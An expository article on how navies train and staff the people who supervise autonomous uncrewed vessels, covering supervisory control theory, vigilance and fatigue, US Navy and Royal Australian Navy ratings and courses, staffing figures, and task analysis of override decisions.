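# Training and staffing the people who supervise autonomous military systems: skills, watch length and loss of attention

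## What supervising an autonomous platform involves

An uncrewed platform is a vessel, aircraft or vehicle with nobody aboard. Many can now hold a route, keep clear of other traffic and regulate their own engines for hours at a time, but people remain responsible for them. A supervisor monitors one or more of these platforms, sets their tasks and intervenes when necessary, working from a control room ashore, another ship or another country. Navies and companies mostly call this person an "operator", a word that also covers people who steer by hand.

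The work is moving from trials into fleet service. On 14 October 2026 the acting US Navy secretary announced that the Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group had deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel, according to Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* Later that month, Seck (2026) reported in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* that the service wanted such vessels to have a larger role. Four prototypes had already crossed the Pacific, covering 46,651 nautical miles between them, and the US Navy says they did so mainly under autonomous navigation.

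Although these prototypes are called "uncrewed", their mileage should not be read as distance covered with nobody aboard. A photograph in U.S. 3rd Fleet's *USVDIV-1 Return to Homeport* (2024) shows sailors lining the rails of one of them, the Ranger, as it moored at the end of the voyage. Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW* describes an override on the bridge panel that lets a small embarked crew take control in an emergency.

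### A quiet watch

The following example describes one evening in a control station ashore, with a single uncrewed surface vessel on patrol a few hundred miles away. The times are invented, but the events are ordinary.

The supervisor arrives twenty minutes before her watch begins at 20:00. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that people who ran industrial plants by hand also came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. The outgoing supervisor tells her where the vessel is, what traffic and weather lie ahead, which sensor has been giving trouble, and what the vessel will do if it loses contact. He then leaves, and she takes over responsibility for the vessel.

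She spends the first 15 minutes on the route. She compares the planned track with the chart and the forecast, finds a leg that passes too close to a fishing ground, moves two waypoints and sends the change. After that she watches the displays, which show position, heading, speed, fuel, engine temperatures, the radar picture and the quality of the data link. Once an hour she writes the main values in a log. At 21:30 a colleague takes the console for 15 minutes while she gets coffee.

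At 22:40 an alert sounds because a merchant ship will pass within a mile of the vessel. The onboard software has begun a turn to starboard. The supervisor has to judge whether the contact is real, whether the turn obeys the collision rules, and whether it takes the vessel towards anything else. The turn looks right, so she lets it stand, four minutes after the alert.

At 23:25 the data link drops. Control centres reach their vessels by radio, mobile-phone network or satellite, and any of these can fail. The training syllabus in Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2023) covers these three channels. The vessel keeps following its stored instructions. The supervisor can try the backup channel and estimate the vessel's position, but she can't steer it. A frozen display looks much like the display of a vessel on which nothing is happening, so she has to notice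 that the numbers have stopped changing. The link returns after six minutes, and she spends another five checking what happened in the gap. At midnight she briefs the colleague who had the vessel before her and hands it back.

The supervisor has been busy with the vessel for about half an hour in four hours. At 22:40 she decided to do nothing, but she needed nearly everything she knew about ships to decide that.

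### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term supervisory control when a computer runs the platform and a person gives it instructions and checks its state from time to time. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) gives a stricter definition by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Under this definition, people program the computer intermittently and receive information from it continually, while the computer "closes an autonomous control loop" through its own sensors and actuators.

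Closing a loop means measuring the result of an action and correcting for it. An autopilot does this when it compares the vessel's heading with the ordered heading, moves the rudder and measures again. The supervisor closes a second, slower loop around that one. She orders a route, later checks the vessel's position, and changes the order if she isn't satisfied. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew the two loops as two kinds of computer, one that deals with the person and one or more that deal with the task, usually linked by limited or delayed communications. That link is a large part of the reason for the design, because anyone who steers through a delayed picture tends to correct too late and too much. The fast loop therefore belongs aboard the vessel, where there is no delay.

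The idea has naval roots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and the Office of Naval Research paid for the 1984 report, in which Sheridan gave the supervisor six jobs. These were to plan, instruct the computer, monitor what it does, discover when it has failed or finished, intervene, and learn from experience. Monitoring took up nearly all of the quiet watch. The main reasons for having a supervisor are to discover when the computer has failed or finished and to intervene.

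### From steering one vessel to supervising several

Arrangements differ in how much the computer does and in how many platforms each person handles. At one end, a person steers by remote control, moving the rudder and throttle through a data link. Task load, meaning how often the person has to do something, is high and fairly constant. The work is tiring, but it keeps the person practised and informed. It also requires many people. MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* describes the pattern that held for decades as "One uncrewed system, many joysticks, many operators", and each operator aboard a warship needs a bunk and meals.

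Supervising one autonomous platform comes next, and here task load collapses. Most of the watch is waiting.

Supervising several platforms increases the workload again, but navies and companies want to move in this direction. The US Navy tested this in April 2025, when staff in Naples controlled uncrewed systems off the coast of Portugal. *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center* (Holloway, 2025) reported that the trial had validated one operator's ability to manage air, surface and underwater vehicles together. This is the developers' own assessment, and it includes no measurements of the operator's workload. In *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, Gilissen (2026) sees the same shift beginning in the civilian survey industry, from one operator for each vessel to operators who oversee several.

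Some simple arithmetic shows what happens to the supervisor. Utilization is the share of time in which she is busy with the task. If each vessel needs attention *r* times an hour, for *t* hours each time, then *N* vessels give a utilization of *N* × *r* × *t*. Suppose each vessel needs her twice an hour for three minutes. One vessel then keeps her busy 10 per cent of the time, and six keep her busy 60 per cent, which sounds comfortable. But if the alerts come independently and at random, the chance that another vessel will need her while she is dealing with the first is about 10 per cent with two vessels and about 39 per cent with six. Real alerts are probably worse than random ones, since a squall or a failed satellite channel affects several vessels at once. So the load of supervising several platforms is uneven as well as higher, with quiet stretches and pile-ups in the same watch, and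 an average conceals both. (How many platforms one person can manage, the fan-out, is a staffing question in its own right.)

Official scales of autonomy do not capture much of what supervising a platform involves. According to gCaptain's summary, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, uses four levels, which run from ships with automated decision support to ships that make decisions without human involvement. These levels describe the ship, not how many ships one person supervises or how often each needs attention. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence and its maritime regulator were still working out the classification for British naval vessels, according to Allison (2026), in *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*.

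### The irony of automation

There is an old argument that a system that demands less can be harder to supervise. A vessel that needs a correction every ten minutes is a nuisance, but its supervisor always knows where it is and how it handles. A dependable vessel needs nothing for hours or days, so its supervisor gets no practice and has little reason to stay engaged, yet she must still act when something breaks.

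A supervisor's responsibility does not shrink along with her workload. Under the code for autonomous cargo ships that took effect in July 2026, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not aboard (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The code is voluntary and does not cover warships, but a navy is unlikely to ask less of its own commanders.

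Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the argument in a paper about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She wrote that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over from it.

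Taking over is hard because skill fades without use. After months of monitoring, a formerly expert operator may handle the controls like a beginner, just when something has gone wrong and more skill than usual is needed. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. An operator who has not been steering also has no current picture of the situation, so she must either act at once on very little information or spend time gathering more while the problem develops.

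Bainbridge held that people cannot watch effectively for rare abnormalities over long periods, so an alarm has to do it, which leaves open who will notice if the alarm fails. Requiring a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. An autopilot compensating for a slowly failing thruster, for example, will hold a perfect heading until the rudder can turn no further. It is also odd to ask a person to check the work of a computer that designers installed because it does the job better than a person.

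Bainbridge thought the resulting job was one of the worst kinds, because it is very boring but carries great responsibility, and gives operators no chance to acquire or keep the abilities they need to handle that responsibility. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Bainbridge argued that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She supported this with illustrations rather than an experiment, and did not establish how steep the decline is. People often summarize the problem as a broader rule, which Hart repeats, that the more reliable the automation is, the worse people monitor it.

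More reliable automation can make a vessel safer even if its supervisor misses a larger share of the failures. Suppose one system fails ten times a year and its supervisor misses one failure in ten, while a better system fails once a year and its supervisor misses half. The better system has one missed failure every two years, compared with one every year for the other. But its supervisor is a less effective safeguard. A safety case that assumes she will catch nine failures in ten is wrong, because she catches only five, and the error grows as the system becomes more reliable. This is why Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

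The argument about plants should carry over directly to ships for the loss of skill and of the running picture, because both depend on what the person does all day. The time available is different. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and contrasted this with an aircraft, which has to keep flying. A slow vessel in open water can often stop, but in a shipping lane or near an enemy, stopping may be the worst option.

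### Four ways to miss an alert

Writers on monitoring work often use "inattention" for several different conditions. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) treats vigilance, boredom and complacency as separate states, but warns that such states are hard to define precisely or measure directly. Sleep loss is a fourth condition.

Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare, unpredictable signals over a long period. The vigilance decrement is the drop in detections, or the slowing of responses, as monitoring continues without a break. Psychologists measure it in the laboratory with long, dull detection tasks. A rested and willing supervisor may be showing the decrement if she spots a faint radar contact ten minutes into her watch but misses an identical one an hour later.

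Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of wanting to be occupied and finding nothing engaging in the task. A supervisor who redraws a good route at 22:00 just for something to do is bored, even though she may be wide awake and may not have missed anything.

Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform, caused by lost sleep, time of day or long hours of work. A supervisor who slept four hours and misreads a bearing in the first five minutes of her watch is fatigued. The vigilance decrement, which is the decline in attention over a watch, can't explain her mistake because her watch has only just started.

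Over-trust, which many researchers call complacency, means relying on automation more than its abilities warrant. It can affect even a supervisor who is rested and interested in her work. For example, the software labels a fishing boat as a buoy, and she doesn't check the camera picture because the label has been right for months. Over-trust is hard to identify beforehand, since relying on a good system is sensible nearly every time.

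The four can occur together, and each makes the others harder to detect. If a supervisor misses an alert at 03:00, investigators can rarely tell from the log alone which of the four caused it. The cause matters because the remedies differ. A fifteen-minute break does not make up for a lost night's sleep, and even a well-rested supervisor needs training to know where the software goes wrong.

### Time on task, watch and shift

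Advice about how long people should monitor is easy to misread because "hours on duty" can mean three things. Time on task is how long someone has been monitoring since their last break. A watch is a period of duty at one station. A shift is the whole working period in a day, and may include several spells of monitoring as well as breaks and other work. In the US Navy, that other work can include repairs. Sanders (2025) reports in *Where Robots Dare* that the Navy's new robotics specialists have to fix the platforms as well as run them.

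Suppose the supervisor in the quiet watch started her shift at 18:00 with two hours of maintenance. When the link drops at 23:25, she is nearly five and a half hours into her shift and nearly three and a half into her watch, but her time on task is only one hour and forty minutes because she had a break at 21:30. The vigilance decrement depends on time on task, while fatigue depends more on time since the start of the shift and when she last slept. A rule that limits watches to four hours doesn't limit unbroken monitoring within a watch, and it still allows a twelve-hour shift.

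The British civilian notice *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators* refers remote operators both to guidance on keeping a safe navigational watch and to guidance on managing fatigue ashore. Ocean Infinity, a company that runs vessels from control centres on land, says in MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that shift patterns and handovers change when the work moves ashore. A supervisor on land can go home to sleep, unlike a ship's watchkeeper, but she starts each watch without having felt the weather or heard the engines while off duty.

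## The posts, courses and units that navies have created

Before a navy can put a supervisor on watch, it has to decide her trade, who teaches her and which unit she serves in. The US Navy and the Royal Australian Navy have published a good deal about these decisions, mostly in announcements, personnel figures and plans. These sources are good evidence of which posts exist and how many people fill them, but weaker evidence of how well those people supervise, since a navy announcing a new course has reason to praise it.

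### A separate trade for enlisted sailors

On 22 February 2024 the US Navy created a new rating, its term for an enlisted sailor's trade, called Robotics Warfare Specialist. Vice Admiral Richard Cheeseman's message to the whole service, *Establishment of the Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating* (U.S. Navy, 2024, NAVADMIN 036/24), made the new specialists the Navy's experts on computer vision, autonomous navigation, data systems and machine learning aboard its robotic platforms. Five days later Master Chief Christopher Rambert, a former aviation electrician who already managed careers in the field, became the rating's first member. According to *Navy Pins First Robotics Warfare Specialist* (Mullinax, 2024), the preparations had taken more than three years, and no other American service had an enlisted workforce devoted to uncrewed and autonomous systems.

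The Navy first filled the rating from its own ranks. Sailors from any trade could apply if they were between paygrade E-4, a junior petty officer, and E-9, a master chief. The Navy mainly wanted people who had already worked in uncrewed-vehicle divisions or held a relevant qualification code, and Cheeseman warned that the rating would at first be "small and highly selective". According to its personnel website, the Navy now requires one of seven such codes, a security clearance, US citizenship and a score of at least 222 on one of three combinations of aptitude tests. The tests cover arithmetic, mathematics, electronics, general science, verbal skill, mechanical comprehension and assembling objects, but they don't measure how long a person can keep watching for something that rarely happens.

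Halldale's *Insights on US Navy’s New Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating*, an article from a military training publisher, lists the seven codes, which also show what experience the first members brought. Three are for underwater vehicles, two for aircraft, and two for expeditionary teams that use several kinds of vehicle. No code covers surface vessels alone, so a sailor can enter the rating without ever having had to judge the movements of a crossing merchant ship.

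On 27 August 2024 the U.S. Navy opened the Robotics Warfare Specialist rating to new recruits, and the first of them took the oath in Phoenix that day. The Navy's counts for December (*Robotics Warfare Specialist*, 2025), March (*Robotics Warfare Specialist*, 2026) and July (an update with the same title, 2026) show that the rating has grown since then.

| Date | Members | Authorised for fiscal 2026 | Members at E-4 | Authorised at E-4 |
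|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | 396 | 514 | 11 | 85 |
| 20 March 2026 | 428 | 452 | 16 | 48 |
| 17 July 2026 | 461 | 452 | 16 | 48 |

The rating went from 77 per cent of its authorised strength to 102 per cent in seven months. Its membership rose by 65, which accounts for only about half of that improvement. The rest came from the Navy cutting the authorised number by 62.

The total also obscures a shortage of E-4s. In July the rating had only a third of the E-4s it was supposed to have, but 54 sailors below E-4, nearly three times the 19 authorised. These junior sailors will presumably fill the gap as they are promoted. Until then, petty officers above E-4 must do much of the hands-on work that the Navy expects from E-4s.

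The Navy has authorised 502 specialists for fiscal 2027, 11 per cent more than the year before. The uncrewed fleet is due to grow much faster. A Navy official expected the number of medium uncrewed surface vessels to rise from about four in April 2026 to more than 30 by 2030, alongside thousands of smaller vessels and aircraft, according to Military Times' *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (2026). Unless the rating expands much more in later years, each specialist will have to handle more platforms, or sailors from other trades will have to stand some of the watches.

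### How the specialists learn the work

Lieutenant Meagan Morrison, a Navy spokesperson, described the training to Halldale in March 2024. Recruits would start at the basic school for electronics technicians and then take an advanced course before joining the rating. The Navy planned to have a basic school for the rating itself ready by fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026. Sailors who converted from other trades already had much of the training they needed. Navy instructors taught most courses, and contractors taught only those on relatively new platforms. Students usually began with e-learning and then did practical work. A year later, Sanders still described the training pipeline as under development.

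Meanwhile, the Office of Naval Research and Carnegie Mellon University tried a shorter course, which the university piloted in 2024 and ran again in 2025. Snyder (2025) describes the second round's final competition, in which two sailors used small amphibious robots to map a lakeshore while others monitored a reconnaissance robot as it crawled through a maze and found a simulated hazardous object. The course lasted six weeks, according to *Pioneers of the Future* (2025), a video from DVIDS, the US military's media service. The students had enlisted without a fixed trade, and they learned to assemble, operate and maintain robots and to plan missions. The maze exercise was good practice in handling robots, but it did little to prepare trainees for waiting, because the robot gave them something to follow nearly all the time.

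The U.S. Navy's occupational standard *Robotics Warfare Specialist (RW)* (2026), updated in April 2026, lists nearly 80 maintenance tasks and 21 vehicle-operating tasks for the specialists who do the hands-on work. The operating tasks include monitoring the vehicle and its control station, and handing over a mission while the vehicle is on station, both of which start at E-4. These counts don't measure how long each task takes, and monitoring alone could fill most of a watch. But a training school that gave each task equal time would prepare specialists much better to repair a vehicle than to supervise it.

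### Officers and their units

Surface warfare officers who specialise in uncrewed vessels have a separate programme, which the Navy abbreviates to SWO-U. In March 2026, Ensigns Patrick Close and Andrew Xie became the first two junior officers in the programme to complete a twelve-month tour at Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 1. According to DVIDS's *First SWO U Officers set to bring unmanned expertise to the Fleet*, they supported operations, planned missions, led sailors, dealt with companies and earned an additional qualification in unmanned surface systems. They then left for the basic course for division officers and their first warships. Officers on this path will alternate between conventional warships and uncrewed units, with postings ashore in between.

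Unusually, Close and Xie worked with uncrewed vessels on their first tours, before they had qualified on a warship, where officers learn to judge traffic. This may not have mattered much for planning and leading sailors, but it would matter more for an officer who, like the supervisor in the quiet watch, had to decide whether to override a turn the vessel had made on its own.

The Naval Academy has begun to teach future officers about robotic systems before they are commissioned. In July and August 2026, midshipmen launched these systems from 100-foot patrol craft for the first time, during a training block called YP NEXT that also covered seamanship and navigation. The U.S. Department of War reported that companies gave hands-on instruction and that the midshipmen used specially coded search patterns to map the seabed and track targets in a simulated mission. The academy intends to spread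 the subject over all four years of study, so the summer training is best seen as an introduction for future commanders, few of whom will spend their careers at a supervisor's console.

The US Navy has been adding units for these people. It formed its first unit for uncrewed surface craft in 2022, according to Halldale, and Squadron 3 followed in May 2024 (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *Meet the Navy's newest sea drone squadron*). In January 2026 Captain Garrett Miller, who oversees the surface units, announced three new divisions. He said the Navy's stock of small uncrewed surface vessels had grown from four to hundreds during 2025 (Fletcher, 2026, *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*).

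Work in these units varies greatly with the size of the vessel. Division 32 uses a 16-foot boat called the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, and in July 2026 it carried out the boat's first live firing, at a decommissioned ship off Hawaii. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that operators can steer the boat by hand, give it a target to follow by radar, or control several boats as a swarm. A sailor may therefore switch between steering and supervising during one exercise. Long, quiet watches are more likely in Chimera Detachment Alpha, which the Navy activated in January 2026 to run five medium vessels: Seahawk, Sea Hunter, Defiant, Mariner and Ranger.

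Sailors in the detachment can earn the Craftmaster pin, a badge the Navy previously gave to harbour pilots and to enlisted people in charge of tugs and landing craft. Officials extended it to them because the skills needed to run a medium vessel "while onboard, in and out of port" meet the existing requirements, according to Military Times' *Navy unmanned vessel operators are now earning specialized badges* (2026). So the pin shows that a sailor can handle the vessel from its own deck, but not that she can supervise it from a control room several hundred miles away. The officials expected future vessels to enter and leave port by themselves, which would probably change who is eligible. They were still developing a separate qualification for operators of uncrewed surface vessels.

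Experience in the unit can fill only part of this gap, because medium vessels so rarely need anyone to take over. Captain Scot Searles, the programme manager, said in The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Launches its First Purpose-Built Midsize USV* (2024) that the crews aboard four vessels had to switch off the autonomous navigation only 13 times during the 2023 Pacific voyage, which lasted about five months. That is about eight times a year per vessel, so a supervisor who had one vessel for a third of every day would take over two or three times during a twelve-month tour. She would deal with other faults more often, since some mechanical, communications or software system needed attention about once a fortnight. But two or three takeovers a year aren't enough to learn from, so most of her practice would have to come from a simulator.

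### Who supervises the Seahawk

One of these vessels, the Seahawk, left its home waters with a carrier strike group in autumn 2026. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) puts the carrier's departure from San Diego in late September, while The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives 8 October. Neither article identifies who supervises the vessel at sea.

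The two obvious candidates for supervising the Seahawk on deployment are Chimera Detachment Alpha, which ran it beforehand, and the strike group's own crews. The vessel's builder, Leidos, said in September that personnel from the carrier Theodore Roosevelt had operated it during the Rim of the Pacific exercise near Hawaii that year. The destroyer Chafee had also practised refuelling it. If the carrier's sailors kept the job on deployment, people from ordinary naval trades may be supervising the Navy's most prominent uncrewed vessel, and their training would matter a good deal. However, a builder's press release is weak evidence of how the Navy organises a deployment.

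### A centre to train the fleet

On 24 September 2026 the US Navy announced a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center at Little Creek, Virginia. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, wrote that "a prototype is not combat power" and argued that combat power comes when a trained sailor can use a reliable system with the right maintenance, networks and command arrangements behind it. Ceder, who covers the Navy for Military Times, reported that the centre will first teach the sailors there to understand the systems well enough to use them in combat. It will also develop a way to teach this to the rest of the Navy.

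Its staff will write guidelines for how commanders plan missions and set the limits within which autonomous systems act. Ceder noted that these limits matter most when a system loses contact with the people responsible for it. The staff will also test new systems at sea with degraded communications and simulated threats.

According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center*, the centre covers air, surface and underwater systems and reports to Fleet Forces Command. Its first commander is Rear Admiral Melvin Smith. It doesn't take over existing units, and a separate office buys the equipment. This leaves room for local experiments, but the people who write the courses don't choose the consoles supervisors will use.

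Divided responsibility has caused the Navy trouble before. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed more than 200 officials and found that changing leaders and separate budgets for air, surface and underwater systems had slowed the Navy's progress. GAO's public summary, *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (June 2026), covers leadership and acquisition, so its criticisms don't show how well supervisors are trained.

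### Australia's plans and courses

The Royal Australian Navy began with a broader workforce plan. In its *RAS-AI Strategy 2040*, launched in October 2020, it admitted that it did not yet have many of the skills it needed to use robotic systems. It proposed creating or redefining categories of specialist, including technicians, data specialists, operators and testers. Everyone in the navy would also learn the basics of autonomous systems, beginning in initial training if possible.

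The strategy also describes how an operator's job should change. At first, operators would mainly need skills in flying or driving. As control systems improved, they would move from hand control to supervisory control, directing and monitoring teams of machines. The planners expected people already in the job to go through this change, which would be gradual for some trades, such as combat systems operators, and disruptive for others.

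The follow-up, the Royal Australian Navy's *RAS-AI Campaign Plan 2025*, dates from soon after the AUKUS defence agreement of September 2021, despite the year in its title. At the time, the navy used an average of four people for each robotic platform. It wanted to reverse this ratio "in the short term", so that one person would handle four platforms. Twelve platforms would need three people instead of 48. The plan does not specify whether the four people included maintainers and launch crews, or whether they covered one watch or a whole day, so the two ratios may not count the same kinds of work.

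To make this possible, the navy planned a common control system through which one person could supervise several kinds of platform. The planners expected it to prevent cognitive overload but offered no measurements to support this. They worried mainly about giving people too much information and said little about watches on which almost nothing happens.

Both Australian documents warn against over-trust and call for training that produces users who "trust but verify". The campaign plan says too little trust is harmful too, because operators may switch off automation that would have protected the platform. The navy hoped to set the right level of trust partly through digital twins, which are virtual copies of real systems. The software in training exercises has to be wrong some of the time, or trainees will learn not to check it.

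The plan also introduced a "mastery model", under which the navy would judge people by their abilities with colleagues, with technology and at sea, and would no longer treat rank as the main sign of success. Mine warfare, seabed survey and aviation had the most developed versions of the model.

The mine warfare branch has worked since 2020 with the Australian Maritime College, a civilian institution in Tasmania. By October 2024 the partnership offered eight courses for operators and technicians of underwater and surface vehicles, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *The cutting edge of autonomous technology* (2024). The hundredth course the college had delivered was a Mission Controller Course, whose students graduated on 4 October that year. They learned to plan, supervise and manage missions by underwater vehicles, and received credit towards a national vocational certificate.

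This is the closest thing to a supervisor's course that either navy has announced, though it covers underwater vehicles. Radio doesn't travel far through seawater, so a controller often has little to monitor between launch and recovery and must make most of her decisions while planning the mission. Someone who supervises a surface vessel through a satellite link needs the same planning skills, but must also watch live displays for hours. The navy gets sailors used to real equipment through Autonomous Warrior, a programme of trials and demonstrations that it describes as learning by doing.

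### Specialists, added qualifications or contractors

A navy can make supervision a trade of its own, add it to an existing trade as a qualification, or pay a company to do it. The US Navy does some of each through its enlisted rating, SWO-U officers and Craftmaster pins, and contractors who provide training on new platforms. The Australian strategy also combines specialists, general training and help from industry.

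The US Army has made the bluntest case for a separate trade. In October 2026 it inducted its first ten robotics technicians, warrant officers who take a 19-week course in which they build drones that navigate without satellite positioning or radio. Chief Warrant Officer Jerry Brown said the work "cannot be an additional task or an additional hat" for a member of a special forces team, according to Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026). Special forces soldiers already have many skills to maintain, and drone-building has little to do with most of them. The argument is weaker for a ship's watchkeeper, because a supervisor needs much of the same knowledge of navigation and traffic.

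A separate trade also keeps people in the field for a whole career instead of sending them back to another job after one tour. A specialist who repairs the vessel learns how it fails, which should help her recognise a fault from the control room. But the American rating spreads 461 people over air, ground, surface and underwater systems, and over maintenance as well as operations, so a sailor could move from aerial drones to a medium surface vessel and be a beginner again. She may also never stand a watch on a ship's bridge. Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use applies strongly to such a career.

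The US Navy has so far kept most of its specialists. The July 2026 figures show a reenlistment rate of about 94 per cent for the fiscal year to date, even though the Navy currently pays them no reenlistment bonus and the Australian strategy counts their skills among the most sought after in the job market. That could change quickly in a rating this small and new.

Adding a qualification to an existing trade preserves seafaring skill better than creating a new one. An officer who alternates between warships and uncrewed units will keep handling ships and judging traffic. She can also explain each side to the other, which Close gave as a benefit of his own tour. A navy can also qualify people from its existing crews faster than it can build a new trade. But the officer's knowledge of the uncrewed vessel will fade during her tours elsewhere, and its software may have changed by the time she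 returns. This model needs a refresher course and a qualification that tests remote supervision, which the Craftmaster pin does not.

The Australian planners argued that the navy would need contractors because technology was moving too fast for it to keep up every skill it would need. Companies would have to house, maintain and deliver the systems and help with analysis and decisions. The builder's staff usually know a new vessel better than anyone in uniform. But a navy that leaves supervision to contractors learns less from each voyage and may find it hard to change supplier. The law may also limit what a civilian can direct in combat. The Australian strategy requires human commanders to keep responsibility for decisions, so a contractor supervising a system would still have to answer to a naval officer who understood it well enough to overrule her.

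These arguments are reasonable, but they aren't backed by data on how well people from each background supervise. For the quiet watch, an added qualification for trained watchkeepers seems the best starting point, because the hardest decisions on that watch are about ships and traffic. Specialists would then be most useful for faults that watchkeepers can't diagnose, and contractors for a new vessel's first months.

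### No limit on the watch

The message that created the American rating, the list of tasks for its specialists, and the chapters on people in the two Australian documents set no maximum watch length or time on task. None of these texts mentions vigilance by name. The code for underwater vehicle operators, one of seven that admit a sailor to the American rating, includes a "local or remote watch" among its duties, but Halldale's description gives no length for the watch.

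The occupational standard lists "Monitoring" as a skill and "Selective Attention" as an ability. Both terms come from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. The first is easy to misread, because O\*NET defines monitoring as assessing the performance of oneself, other people or an organisation in order to improve it, which is a manager's skill. Selective attention means concentrating on a task over a period of time without being distracted. That is close to what a supervisor needs, but the Navy doesn't specify how long the concentration must last or set a test for it, and it lists the same ability for the managers who oversee the specialists.

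## Studies of the skills a supervisor needs

The US Navy's task list for its robotics specialists covers what they do, but a course designer also needs to know what they must notice, decide and understand while doing it. The usual way to find out is a task analysis.

### How a task analysis works

An analyst starts with a goal, such as keeping a vessel clear of other traffic, and divides it into tasks, then the tasks into steps. She stops when a step is simple enough to teach and test separately. Wherever a step involves a choice, she writes down what the person has to decide, which cues the decision depends on, and what the person must know to interpret those cues. She gets this from manuals, watching people work, and asking experienced people to talk through difficult cases. A training needs analysis then compares the result with what recruits can already do, and the course covers the difference.

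Some analysts also examine how each step could go wrong. In a University of Southampton doctoral thesis, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) did this for an environmental survey by an uncrewed ship, looking for errors that the control room's design might cause.

Task analysis works best for jobs that people already do. Few people have supervised an uncrewed ship for long, so researchers have to study a similar job or ask experts to imagine the new one. Either way, they can miss difficulties that nobody has encountered yet.

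### Deciding whether to override a turn

At 22:40 in the quiet watch, the vessel began turning to starboard to avoid a merchant ship, and the supervisor let it. Suppose the merchant ship was four miles away, crossing from the vessel's starboard side, and the two were closing at 20 knots. The supervisor then had about 12 minutes before they would meet. The international collision regulations require a power-driven vessel to keep clear of another that is crossing from its starboard side, and to avoid passing ahead of it if possible. The merchant ship's officers would therefore expect the vessel to turn to starboard and pass behind them.

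An analysis of her decision might look like this:

| What she must decide | Cues at the console | What she must know |
|---|---|---|
| Is the contact real, and where is it going? | Radar track, camera picture and the ship's own position broadcasts, and whether they agree | How each sensor fails; that a steady bearing and a shrinking range mean a risk of collision |
| What is the software doing? | Its current mode, its label for the contact, its planned track | Which situations it handles badly |
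| Does the turn obey the rules? | The angle between the ships, their lights, the type of ship | The collision regulations and their exceptions, for example for vessels that are fishing |
| What does the turn lead into? | Charted depth, other contacts, wind and sea | How much room the vessel needs to turn |
| Can she still intervene? | Range, age of the data, quality of the link | The delay between an order and its effect |

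An experienced watchkeeper knows the rules and can quickly see when a turn will take the vessel behind another ship. She may not know how the software combines radar and camera tracks, or how old the picture on her screen is. A robotics specialist may know both but have little practice in judging traffic, so the two need different courses for the same job.

The decision also gets harder to reverse with time, so an override is safest early, when the supervisor knows least about the situation. She took four minutes, a third of the time available. By then the merchant ship's officers had probably seen the vessel turning and might have been relying on it, so an order to swing back to port could have caused the collision she was trying to prevent.

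Official standards call for both quick intervention and an adequate understanding of the situation. Under the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, the override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls, and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take over. In Britain, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework Competency Tables* require operators to recognise when they must intervene and to avoid acting on "scanty information". In a fast encounter a supervisor may not be able to do both, because the vessel keeps turning while she waits for better information.

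A course on whether to override the software should include turns that are right, turns that are wrong, and turns that are right but look odd. If the software is wrong in every exercise, trainees will learn to override it.

### What the studies found

The broadest task analysis comes from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which advises the European Union on safety at sea. EMSA's *CMOROC Project Summary* (2023) reports that between May 2022 and September 2023 the study team analysed the work aboard three kinds of ship: a short-sea feeder ship, a ferry for passengers and vehicles, and a long-haul bulk carrier. The team used this to model how people and machines might share the work in a remote operations centre. From 38 task analyses, EMSA identified four core tasks (monitoring, direct control, emergency response and planning) and five roles. It proposed eight training modules for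 operators and five for senior operators, including one on managing a fleet and taking direct control on demand.

Starting from crewed ships is a good way to make sure that somebody inherits every existing task. It is less likely to uncover tasks that arise only when nobody is aboard, such as noticing that a display has frozen. EMSA's *Competences for MASS ROC Operators* (2023), the final report, acknowledged that the design of these centres and the division of work between ship and shore were still uncertain. (MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ship and ROC for remote operations centre.)

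Lynch studied the decisions people make in the job. A systematic review of earlier research produced seven factors that affect decisions shared between people and machines: decision-support systems, trust, transparency, teamwork, the division of tasks, accountability and awareness of the situation. Lynch then used interviews to develop design and training principles under four headings: forming the right expectations of the automation, supporting the supervisory role, handling digital information, and dealing with faults and recovering the vessel.

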